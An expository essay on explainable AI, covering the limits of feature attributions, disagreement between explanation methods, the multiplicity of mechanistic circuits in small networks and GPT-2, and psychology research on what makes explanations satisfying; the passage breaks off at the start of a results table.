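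Two imaginary lenders show the problem. Both score applicants by income alone, x, in tens of thousands of pounds:

Lender A: s = x

Lender B: s = 2·x − 3·max(0, x − 2)

Lender B runs a scheme for people on modest incomes, so its score rises until an income of 2 and then falls. With both lenders, an applicant with income 3 scores 3 and a person with no income scores 0. Income is the only feature, so a complete method has to attribute the whole 3-point difference to it, giving "income: +3" in both cases. But a small pay rise would raise the applicant's score with lender A and lower it with lender B, and the applicant can't tell from the attribution which kind of lender this is.

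With more features, one can build similar pairs of models from one-feature pieces, whose attributions add up because of linearity. This works for any class of models, including neural networks, that is flexible enough to change in one region while staying the same near the applicant. Suppose someone interprets attributions with a rule such as "if income's attribution is positive, a higher income helps". The rule has one success rate for models where a higher income does help and another for models where it doesn't. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that in the worst case these two rates add up to no more than 1, the same total as tossing a coin, which is right half the time for each kind of model.

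This result describes the worst case. If the applicant knew that the lender used a plain weighted sum, an attribution of +3 for an income of 3 would imply that the score rises by one point per unit of income. Trained networks also need not be as extreme as lender B. But when Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods on trained networks, the methods often did little better than guessing.

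They advise choosing a question first, then running the model as many times as needed to answer it. An income of 3.1 scores 3.1 with lender A and 2.9 with lender B, so one extra run is enough. The plain gradient would also give the right answer here, because it measures the slope directly and isn't a complete method. The bank's staff can use either approach, but an applicant with only the letter can't.

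### Data scientists with conflicting attributions

Before this proof, people who used attributions at work had found that different methods could disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

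Almost all of them thought that raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable, so they didn't count a difference in numbers as a disagreement. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with which sign. Many also compared particular pairs of features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score. One had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal and another in which it counted against it.

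Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of how well two explanations agree. Four calculate the share of the explanations' top few features that match. The first counts features that appear in both lists, the second also requires the same rank, the third the same sign, and the fourth both. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, either by a rank correlation or by the share of pairs that come in the same order. By all six measures, the Shapley and integrated-gradients attributions of the loan refusal agree perfectly when the baseline is a person with no income and no debt, because both methods put debt first and give the same signs, even though the numbers differ.

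Explanation methods agreed less on larger models. Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to models for tables, text and images. One model was a network trained on the records of 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features per record. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that one method's ranking of the features tended to reverse the other's. Sampling error is unlikely to be the cause, because with only seven features the team could calculate the Shapley values exactly, and they ran the other sampling methods until the results settled. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put the same word at the same rank in fewer than a tenth of the top 11 places.

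For images, the explanations from LIME and SHAP, which both treated an image as a set of patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Those from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, were compared pixel by pixel and had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement may be harmless. For the refused loan applicant, income has a gradient of +1 but an integrated-gradients attribution of −1 when the baseline is the approved applicant. Both are correct, because earning more would help the applicant, and earning less than the approved applicant counted against them. Krishna and colleagues suspect that complex models lead different methods to "differently false explanations", which would be a real conflict. Their six measures compare explanations with each other and not with the model, so they can't show how much of the disagreement comes from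 false explanations.

Data scientists still have to choose between explanations that disagree. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half from universities, pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. About a third of the reasons were about the method's theory or how recently it had been published, and another third were that one explanation fitted the person's intuition better. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, 7 used personal rules of thumb and 5 had no way of resolving them. The paper's headline figure of 86 percent is based on these 12 people out of 14, which is a small sample. Still, choosing the more intuitive explanation is a bad policy for anyone who wants to find out whether a model is doing something unexpected.

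Later work suggests that agreement between methods wouldn't be enough either. All complete methods agree about lenders A and B, but none shows whether a pay rise would help. A single method can also give conflicting explanations. In Sudjianto and Burakov's credit simulation, using a new comparison group changed the leading reason for many refusals.

### Counting the explanations of a very small network

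Attributions describe how a network's outputs depend on its inputs, while mechanistic interpretability examines what happens inside the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the standards of mechanistic interpretability lead to a single explanation, a property they call the identifiability of explanations. Páez had in mind the identifiability of the weights, but Méloux and colleagues already had all the weights and could run any experiment they liked.

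They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and otherwise 0. An even smaller network illustrates what they then counted:

h1 = x1 + x2

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − ½)

y = 3·h1 − 4·h2

An output of at least ½ counts as 1.

| Inputs | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one of them 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
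| both 1 | 2 | 1½ | 0 |

In this experiment, a circuit is any set of units and connections that includes a path from the inputs to the output. Méloux and colleagues call a circuit perfect if it still gets every test example right after they remove the rest of the network. In the network above, the only perfect circuit is the whole network, because neither hidden unit can compute XOR without the other.

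An interpretation assigns a logical function to each unit in a circuit. One can read either h1 or h2 as OR ("at least one input is 1") by putting a cut-off between 0 and 1, or as AND ("both inputs are 1") by putting it between 1 and 2. If h1 is OR and h2 is AND, the network computes "at least one, but not both", which is XOR. Swapping the two functions also fits every row of the table, so the circuit has two interpretations.

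To find a mapping, the researcher instead starts with an algorithm, such as "OR but not AND", and looks for units that carry out its steps. To test the mapping, the researcher runs the network on one example, overwrites a unit with the value it had on another example, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Suppose exactly one input is 1, and the researcher overwrites h1 with 2, its value when both inputs are 1. The output becomes 3·2 − 4·½ = 4, which still counts as 1. If h1 is OR, the output should stay at 1, because OR was already true. If h1 were AND, the change would have made AND true and the output should have dropped to 0, so the test rules out that interpretation.

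In the six-unit network, interventions ruled out far less. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. When they started from algorithms instead, they tried only two for XOR and found 159 perfect mappings, with at least one for each algorithm.

The larger total is the weaker evidence because a perfect circuit may contain superfluous parts, so adding a useless connection to one produces another. An interpretation also only had to be consistent with the units' normal values, a test that the wrong account of h1 passes too. The mappings had to hold under interventions, so the two algorithms that passed really do conflict. They give different accounts of the steps by which the same network gets the same answers, and the field's strictest standard test could not distinguish them.

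The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. Méloux and colleagues trained more networks on simple logic functions, with between two and five units in each hidden layer. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had only one mapping. The interpretation counts are too low because the team had to leave out the largest circuits. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity, but going beyond about four functions didn't reduce them further.

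They also tested a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in the MNIST dataset. It was too large to search fully, so they searched only its last few layers, which had three units each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain a valid circuit, combining it with any of the 3,209 gives a circuit for the whole network. This shows that a larger network can have many circuits, but the part they searched was tiny and the circuits might all share the same first half.

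Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would help, because simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. They also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise use any explanation that works. But someone who wants to know how the network reached its answer would be no closer after reading two algorithms that both fit the network.

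### Circuits that share almost nothing

Language models are much larger than the XOR network, and nobody can list all of their circuits. GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP block, which processes it at each word separately. Researchers who study its circuits often use a task called indirect object identification. The model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

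Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for one circuit for this task, then searched for a different one by penalizing reuse of the first circuit's connections. Each circuit had to do the task with all other connections switched off. They found one with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289, and both chose the right name every time. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of those that appeared in either. When Chen and colleagues collected 20 circuits this way, only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

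They also prove that, under mild assumptions, such circuits must exist. Each connection contributes a little to the output, and the number of possible sets of connections grows so quickly with network size that many different sets add up to nearly the same total. If the right answer scores well above the others, a small difference in the total won't change which answer the network gives.

A small overlap does not make the circuits independent, however. Removing the 1,158-connection circuit from the model leaves 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 connections in place, but the remaining network chose the right name only 46 percent of the time. The rest of the network may interfere, or the few shared connections may be essential. Chen and colleagues did find three connections that achieved 86.7 percent by themselves. They could not find an accurate circuit for the whole task without these three,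 but they could after splitting the task in two by the order of the names.

In the full model, removing any one of the three connections left accuracy above 99 percent, while removing any two reduced it to about 31 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that no component is indispensable. This is true of each connection separately, but the three together look quite like a common core.

Some of the variety among circuits also comes from how little they have to explain. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to favor the right name with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The least similar pair overlapped by 6.4 percent in the first group and 34 percent in the second.

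### What two analysts would tell a regulator

The EU AI Act requires companies to file a description of how a high-risk system works, and they could base it on one of these circuits. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file the same description.

An analyst has to choose, among other things, how to search for the circuit, how to switch a connection off, and how to score the result. Mahale varied seven such choices, using only options from published software, and ran every workable combination on GPT-2 small and the task with the two names. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the preset standard. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers dominated it and how many components it involved.

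The 7,561 settings produced nine different statements. The most common (41.1 percent) attributed the behaviour to early layers and many components, and the next (28.5 percent) to late layers and few components. Two settings picked at random gave different statements 73.2 percent of the time. Agreeing on how to score circuits, the most influential of the seven choices, would only reduce this to 59.4 percent. The vaguest version of the explanation for a person affected by a decision allowed only two possible statements, yet it still differed in 39.5 percent of pairs.

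Mahale proposes a simple test for filing such evidence. The company lists the settings that a competent analyst could defend, runs them, and reports how many lead to the most common statement. If the regulator tolerates 5 percent disagreement, at least 95 percent of the settings must lead to that statement. Mahale also considered tolerances of 10 and 20 percent, and 41.1 percent fails all three. One advantage of the test is that the regulator doesn't have to decide which setting is correct.

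The two most common statements contradict each other, and a regulator who received both would not know which to believe. Much of the contradiction comes from the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A large circuit may lie mostly in the early layers while the few most important connections are in the late ones. Each statement could be true of the circuit it describes, but a filing that presented either one as a fact about the whole model would be misleading.

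Size doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Among circuits of the same size, the layers named in the statement still differed in 27.1 percent of pairs. Random circuits of the same sizes differed in 38.2 percent, so the searches did better than chance, but not reliably enough for an official document. This is the clearest case of real conflict in the study, because the analysts would be placing equally large circuits for the same behaviour in different parts of the network.

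The result also comes from one old model and one task. More than half of the settings produced no circuit, and one way of scoring circuits accounted for 52 percent of the rest, instead of the planned 25 percent. Mahale has planned a repeat with a second model but had not run it when the paper came out in August 2026.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Two circuits can look different and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found evidence of this in Pythia, a family of language models whose training data are public. The models had to complete a repeated sequence. After a sequence such as "A B C D" and some distracting words, a model sees "A B C" again and should continue with "D". The researchers varied only how common the words were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five models.

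In the largest model, most of the difference between the circuits for rare and common words came from the search for circuits. Circuits for different word frequencies overlapped by 36.6 percent on average, and repeating the search with words of the same frequency gave circuits that overlapped by only 38.5 percent.

To test whether the remaining difference mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all the circuits and added those found for only one word frequency. If the added connections had a special job, they should have helped mainly with words of that frequency, but they helped with other words 81 to 97 percent as much, depending on the model. The team could also swap internal values between runs on rare and common words without disturbing the computation. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least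 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

This plurality looks harmless, because the searches seem to have found the same copying mechanism each time, along with different optional connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues also built small models that used two separate mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference, so weak tests are probably not why they found no such difference for copying. The tests could still have missed finer differences, such as in what happens at particular word positions.

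Mahale addresses the objection that the conflicting statements might describe one mechanism in different words. If they did, the circuits should get the same examples right and wrong. The circuits agreed on 60 percent of examples, about what one would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

That conclusion seems too strong. The smallest circuits got only about half of the examples right, so they are poor explanations of a model that does the task well, and their unrelated mistakes aren't surprising. The largest got about 95 percent right, which leaves few mistakes to compare. Bayat Makou and colleagues looked at circuits that mostly kept at least 80 percent of the model's accuracy, and changed only the words. Having several circuits may well be harmless if they are all good and found in the same way, but circuits of very different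 quality and size give an analyst conflicting statements.

### Confident answers and alternative neurons

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied groups of individual neurons in four small language models. Three of the models answered questions that take two steps. To reach the answer "Scar" to one question, for example, the model first had to work out that the main character of *The Lion King* is Simba. Yavuz picked 12 neurons and gave them the values they had when the model was asked only who the main character was. The model then answered "Simba". The same procedure made the wrong answer more likely than the right one in 28 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random neurons never did.

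Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. A few neurons were often enough to overturn the model's answer. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neuron in common could each overturn it, so an explanation that named only one group would have been correct but incomplete. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 less confident cases but only 4 of the 13 confident ones, where the model scored the right answer well above the wrong one.

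Yavuz calls this finding exploratory because he chose the dividing line between confident and less confident answers after looking at some of the results. The finding may also have a simple arithmetical explanation. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so if two separate groups can each overcome the right answer's lead, the 12 neurons together must have about twice the effect needed. This is harder when the lead is large. Confident answers may therefore have just as many alternative explanations, but ones that involve more neurons than the 12 Yavuz tested.

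Another of his experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass a common test without explaining the model's answers. The fourth model answered questions about capital cities, and setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27 percent. But giving the neurons the values they had for a different capital made almost no difference. They seem to have supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for every question. Someone who tried only the first intervention could have concluded that these neurons store the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

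### The choice of level

Some of these disagreements might disappear if researchers agreed on the level at which to describe a network. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) with circuits made of single neurons, for six tasks and five language models. They asked whether the same parts appeared across examples of a task, and whether those parts were specific to that task.

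Component circuits were more consistent across examples of a task, while neuron circuits were more specific to their task. A median of 88.6 percent of the component circuit for a single example consisted of parts that appeared in at least half of the task's examples, compared with 3.9 percent for neuron circuits. But removing the component circuit for one task did about as much damage to other tasks as to its own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. Removing a neuron circuit harmed its own task far more than the others. So most of an explanation of addition in terms of components would also apply to a multiple-choice science question, while much of an explanation in terms of neurons changes from one sum to the next.

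These results don't conflict, because they describe the same model at different levels of detail. But Li and Subramani also used two search methods on the same model, task and level, and the component circuits overlapped by only 23 percent on average, which does look like a conflict. Circuits that one of these methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 56 percent. The researcher's choice of method therefore affected which components appeared in the explanation more than the task did.

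The choice of what to switch off can also hide such differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested their circuits in two ways. The first test kept only the connections in the circuit, while the second kept every outgoing connection of any component the circuit used. The second test raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a circuit that passes it may do so largely because of connections that are not in the explanation.

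Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to tell whether networks use different mechanisms or only have different descriptions, without first describing the mechanisms. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. In practice, they make variants of each network by changing parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether the internal values of one network's variants are as similar to those of the other network as to those of the network they came from. If so, the two networks probably work the same way.

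They tried this on 600 small networks that checked whether a list contained each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks used six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. On the task with the two names, GPT-2 and Pythia models averaged at least 0.73 within each family but 0.13 between families, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

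A test like this could show an analyst whether two filings describe the same mechanism. Somebody still has to choose the level of description, since Sun and Toneva hold that two networks can be equivalent only relative to such a level. The test also requires a circuit to start from. Sun and Toneva made variants of the language models by changing components outside the circuits that earlier researchers had found, so a mistake about what belongs to the circuit would carry over into the comparison.

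## Psychology experiments on what people find satisfying in an explanation

Even if the two analysts agreed on how a network reached its decision, the person affected could find no mistake in their account and still be dissatisfied. Psychologists have studied what people want from explanations for decades, mostly by asking volunteers about things like car accidents, illnesses and household devices. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from this research and from philosophy. Miller wrote it because he thought XAI researchers were mostly relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He considers this risky because the people who understand a model best are poor judges of what will help a layperson.

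### Why this happened and not that

If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if they expected her to leave it closed, but a bad one if they wondered why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, since being hot was a reason to do that too. Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the questioner had in mind the foil. A contrastive explanation gives the difference between them. The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed citing a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Contrastive explanations can be much shorter because they can leave out every cause the two cases share.

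Miller describes an experiment in which Chin-Parker and Cantelon showed people robots from different categories. They asked some participants to describe the robots and others to explain why a robot belonged to its category. The first group mentioned significantly more features, while the second concentrated on features that distinguished the categories. Hilton and Slugoski argued that people explain events in a similar way. Most would say that the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because of faulty seals, and hardly anyone would mention the oxygen in the atmosphere, although the explosion needed both. Oxygen is present at every launch, so it doesn't distinguish this one from the launches that went well.

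An explanation that compares a refused loan applicant with a penniless stranger uses the wrong foil if the applicant is thinking of a colleague who got the loan.

Philosophers disagree about whether every why-question has a foil. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, think people sometimes ask out of curiosity how a fact came about and want the whole chain of causes. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) mentions David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks traditional theories could account for them even if they were. For a bank, the harder problem is that people seldom state their foil. Miller suggests assuming they mean the normal case, so an explanation for a patient who tests positive for glaucoma would compare them with typical people who don't have it. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making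 Skills* (2024) instead recommends using the answer the person would have given as the foil, because the explanation can then address a gap in their reasoning.

### A few causes out of many

Even a short story can contain many causes. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a story of a few paragraphs about a Mr Jones, who dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. Hilton later diagrammed the story and found more than 20 events and 30 causes.

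Kahneman and Tversky asked participants to imagine being relatives of Mr Jones and to complete a sentence beginning "if only". When he took an unusual route home, people tended to wish he had taken the normal one. When he took his normal route but left early, they were more likely to wish he had left at the usual time. Participants who instead imagined being relatives of a teenager in the story more often changed something the teenager had done. So people choose unusual causes, but their choice also depends on whose point of view they take. An applicant and a bank manager could easily disagree about the main cause of a refusal without either being wrong about the network.

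People also seem to like explanations with few causes. Read and Marcus-Newhall told participants about Cheryl, who had gained weight and felt tired and sick. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to one that combined three causes: she had stopped exercising, had glandular fever and had caught a stomach virus. This might only be good judgement about probabilities, because three separate misfortunes at once are unlikely. Tania Lombrozo therefore ran a similar experiment in which she told some participants how common each disease was, and chose the figures so that a combination of diseases was sometimes more likely than a single disease. This weakened the preference for a single cause, but the combination still had to be a good deal more likely before people chose it.

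By this evidence, a letter that scored all thirty details of a loan application would give the applicant too many causes, even if every score were correct. But shortening the list also has a risk, because Lombrozo's result shows that people may be happy with a simple explanation that is less likely to be true.

People find statistics less satisfying than causes as explanations. Miller gives the example of a student who asks why she got only 50 percent in an exam. She won't be satisfied to learn that most students scored about the same, and would want to know what was wrong with her own answers. Similarly, a refused loan applicant who hears that many people with similar debts default may still ask what this has to do with them.

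### Explaining as part of a conversation

Ben Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who was facing an assault charge after a fight at school. Each participant then explained the assault to a partner, who was really one of the researchers. Some participants believed their partner already knew about George himself, some believed the partner knew about the circumstances of the fight, and others believed the partner knew about neither. Participants explained the same fight differently depending on what they thought their partner knew, mostly picking a cause they thought would be news to the partner.

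Hilton concluded that explanations follow the ordinary rules of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice set out. Roughly, speakers should say what they believe to be true, say no more than they need to, stay relevant and be clear. A letter that reported "a Shapley value of −3 for debt" would break the last rule because most applicants wouldn't know what a Shapley value is.

Listeners rely on these rules too, so true but irrelevant information can mislead them. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict the grades of a student called David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Compared with people who knew only the hours, participants who also got irrelevant facts about David predicted better grades when he studied 3 hours and worse grades when he studied 31. They had apparently assumed the extra facts mattered. The effect disappeared in a later study when Tetlock and colleagues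 told participants that the facts had been chosen at random.

Miller expects the same problem when an AI system displays a long chain of causes, since the less relevant parts may dilute the important ones. This creates a difficulty for anyone who judges explanations only by their faithfulness, because adding a tiny but real contribution makes an attribution more complete but may also lead a reader to underestimate an important factor such as debt.

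### The level of the answer and its use

People's purposes affect which explanations they prefer. Vasilyeva and colleagues gave participants one of three tasks: working out what causes a trait in some organisms, sorting the organisms into groups, or working out what the trait is for. Participants gave higher ratings to the type of explanation that suited their task. People who want explanations of AI also want different ones for different purposes. Yao's list of these people includes developers, who want to check a model's performance, and the people it affects, who want to know whether it is fair.

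The wording of a question doesn't always reveal its purpose. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" An answer about short-range radio waves would be correct, but this person wants instructions. A loan applicant who asks how the decision works would likewise get an answer at the wrong level if the bank described the circuit that computes the score. An applicant who only wants to know what to change before applying again has no use for the fact that training pushed a weight down to −2.

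The level of an explanation can also affect what people infer later. Lombrozo told participants about an invented flower, the holing, which bends over as it grows. A chemical in the stem causes the bending, which lets pollen brush onto the fur of field mice. When she asked why holings bend, some people mentioned the chemical and others the pollen. Both answers were correct, but those who had mentioned the chemical were more likely to expect a new flower with the same chemical to bend.

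### The illusion of explanatory depth

The experiments so far concern what people choose or prefer, and don't show whether people who are satisfied with an explanation understand what it explains. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophical paper, distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding and argues that people often have one without the other. Its main evidence is a series of experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, which began with a 2002 paper on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth.

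*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes a procedure in which participants first learned to use a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to cause the next. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

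The ratings fell after people tried to explain, though the first ratings weren't especially high. In an interview with Cook in *You Do Not Think Alone*, the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman put the first ratings at about the middle of the scale. The average drop in two of the studies was about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49), a moderate effect. People were better at judging their knowledge of capital cities, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. Keil thinks people recognise roughly what kind of thing a device is and how it behaves, and mistake this for knowing the details.

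The result has held up well. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people. Other researchers have found it in children and experts, and for political policies. The causes of the illusion are less clear. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found a larger illusion for topics that people felt they ought to understand, but in their 2024 experiment, which asked 255 students about their country's history, this feeling made no direct difference. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. Some of the drop may therefore come from a general loss of confidence rather than from noticing a particular gap in one's knowledge of zippers.

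The illusion matters for XAI because the easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to ask people whether they understood it. A loan applicant who reads that their debt was too high may well say yes. Asking them to predict the decision for the higher-earning neighbour would be a better test. Miller cites the philosopher Michael Scriven's similar point that someone who understands a topic should be able to answer new questions about it, not just repeat what they heard.

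Explaining things to oneself doesn't always help. Williams and colleagues had people learn to sort examples into categories, and asked some of them to explain the categories while learning. Those people did better on new cases that followed the general pattern but worse on exceptions. An applicant who came up with the explanation "too much debt" could make the same mistake about the neighbour.

### The appeal of irrelevant science

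In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether scientific detail could make a bad explanation more attractive. One item was about the "curse of knowledge", the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some participants read these explanations with an added remark about brain scans and the frontal lobe that did nothing to explain the finding.

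*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes how Weisberg's team tested 81 novices, 22 neuroscience students and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding text about brain scans made novices and students rate bad explanations higher, but made experts less satisfied with good ones. The added text also makes an explanation longer, and *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found in a study of 322 people that longer explanations get higher ratings. The neuroscience raised ratings beyond the effect of length.

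In *The seductive allure is a reductive allure* (2016; abstract quoted on the linguistics blog Language Log), Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor then asked whether neuroscience was the only science whose irrelevant details made explanations more appealing. They found that, across several fields, people preferred explanations with irrelevant information from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological.

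Later results are mixed. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 people, which found that neuroscience had a mild effect on laypeople's ratings. In their own online study of 430 people, neuroscience also mainly swayed those with less expertise. People rated good explanations only slightly above bad ones, a surprisingly small difference. Over the years, the team had run a classroom version with 887 students, using only the item about the curse of knowledge and a scale from −2 to 2. In that version, the brain scans lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed that of the bad one.

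In *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025) ran three preregistered experiments, some with identical materials, and could not reproduce the broader effect that Hopkins and colleagues had claimed. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than psychologists had thought and may be changing over time. It seems safe to say that irrelevant neuroscience sometimes makes explanations a little more attractive to laypeople. It is doubtful that lower-level detail in general does so, so a bank couldn't count on a mention of hidden units to make its explanation more attractive.

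Still, unfamiliar terms don't reliably leave people dissatisfied, even when they prevent understanding. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists other cases in which satisfaction doesn't match accuracy. For example, people prefer explanations that include an empty label for the thing being explained. They might like "We refused your application because of your elevated risk profile" for this reason, although it does little more than rename the refusal.

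### Simple and complex explanations

Some evidence also contradicts the preference for few causes. Lim (2018), in *Easy Explanations or Elaborate Elucidations?*, contrasts Lombrozo's results with a 2017 study by Zemla and colleagues, who used real explanations instead of invented diseases. They took 24 from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers, and had 235 people each rate one. The more separate causes an explanation mentioned, the higher its rating tended to be (a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match). Ratings correlated even more strongly, at 0.79, with how well written people found the explanation.

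Explanations on a forum differ in many ways, so Zemla and colleagues followed up with a controlled experiment. They wrote two explanations for each of six questions, such as why China's population was growing despite the one-child policy, and made a third by combining the two. Of 90 participants, 75 gave the combined explanations higher ratings on average. This held even for most explanations that gave more causes than participants had said a good answer should have.

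The two sets of experiments gave people different tasks. Lombrozo's participants had to work out which diseases a patient had, so each extra disease was another claim that could be false. Zemla's participants read finished explanations and seem to have taken the causes as true, in which case each extra cause made the result look more inevitable. One of the explanations attributed China's growth partly to a falling death rate, but the death rate had risen slightly. Lim suggests that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the thing it explains. This would account for much of the evidence, but Zemla's participants didn't mark explanations down for being too complex.

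A person who gets a letter from a bank is more like Zemla's participants, because they read a finished explanation they can't check. They may prefer six reasons to two if each looks relevant, and not notice that one is wrong. The number of causes that counts as too many therefore varies.

If people can be satisfied with explanations that are wrong or empty, then satisfaction is a poor measure of success for XAI and a risky goal. Miller notes that an explainer may want to create trust while the listener wants to understand. He suggests that a less likely explanation could sometimes be better if it convinced people to act in a positive way. This might be defensible for sensible medical advice, but an applicant refused by a bank has reason to object if the bank chose its explanation because it sounds convincing.

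Few of these experiments involved AI. People have used zippers and have some idea of why a teenager might hit someone, but most have no such ideas about a neural network. The participants also had little at stake, unlike someone who needs a loan. And many of the studies measured which explanations people gave or liked, so they can't show that a contrastive explanation with two causes would help an applicant predict the bank's decisions. An exception in Miller's survey is a study by Todd Kulesza and colleagues of a system that recommended songs. Users understood the system most accurately when explanations were both correct and complete, but they didn't think these explanations were worth the effort.

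## Experiments on what lay users learn from AI explanations

Researchers can test whether people understand an AI system by asking them to predict what it will do, which they call forward simulation. A person sees an input, such as a loan application, perhaps with an explanation, and predicts the model's output. The prediction is correct if it matches that output, even if the model's decision is a bad one. If a bank's model refuses reliable borrowers who rent their homes, someone who understands the model should predict those refusals.

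*CoAX* (2026), which models how people reason from feature attributions, treats this ability as the basis for more ambitious uses of explanations, such as auditing a model. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) also uses counterfactual simulation, in which a person changes part of the input to get a different prediction. An applicant who understood the loan network could work out that the neighbour with income 6 and debt 2 would still get the loan with another £3,300 of debt, but not with much more.

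Some researchers still collect users' own ratings instead. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that people felt they understood an AI's decisions better, and trusted the AI more, when the explanatory charts came with text written by a language model.

### Heat maps with known errors

If explanations fail people because they are unfaithful to the model, more faithful ones should help. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with forward simulation. They invented both the data and the AI, because nobody knows for certain what the correct explanation of a real network is.

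The 200 online participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw a series of jagged curves. A computer had drawn each curve at random and then added a peak or a valley somewhere along it, covering 15 percent of its length. The supposed AI put curves with an added peak in class A and those with an added valley in class B. The random part of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to spot.

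For one group, a heat map highlighted exactly the added peak or valley that the AI's decision depended on. For the others, Baer and colleagues shifted the highlighted region sideways, so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it was in the right place. Participants still had to work out what in the highlighted region determined the AI's answer. They practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each guess, and then predicted its answers for 20 new curves without feedback. Random guessing would get half of them right.

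| Correctness of the heat map | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
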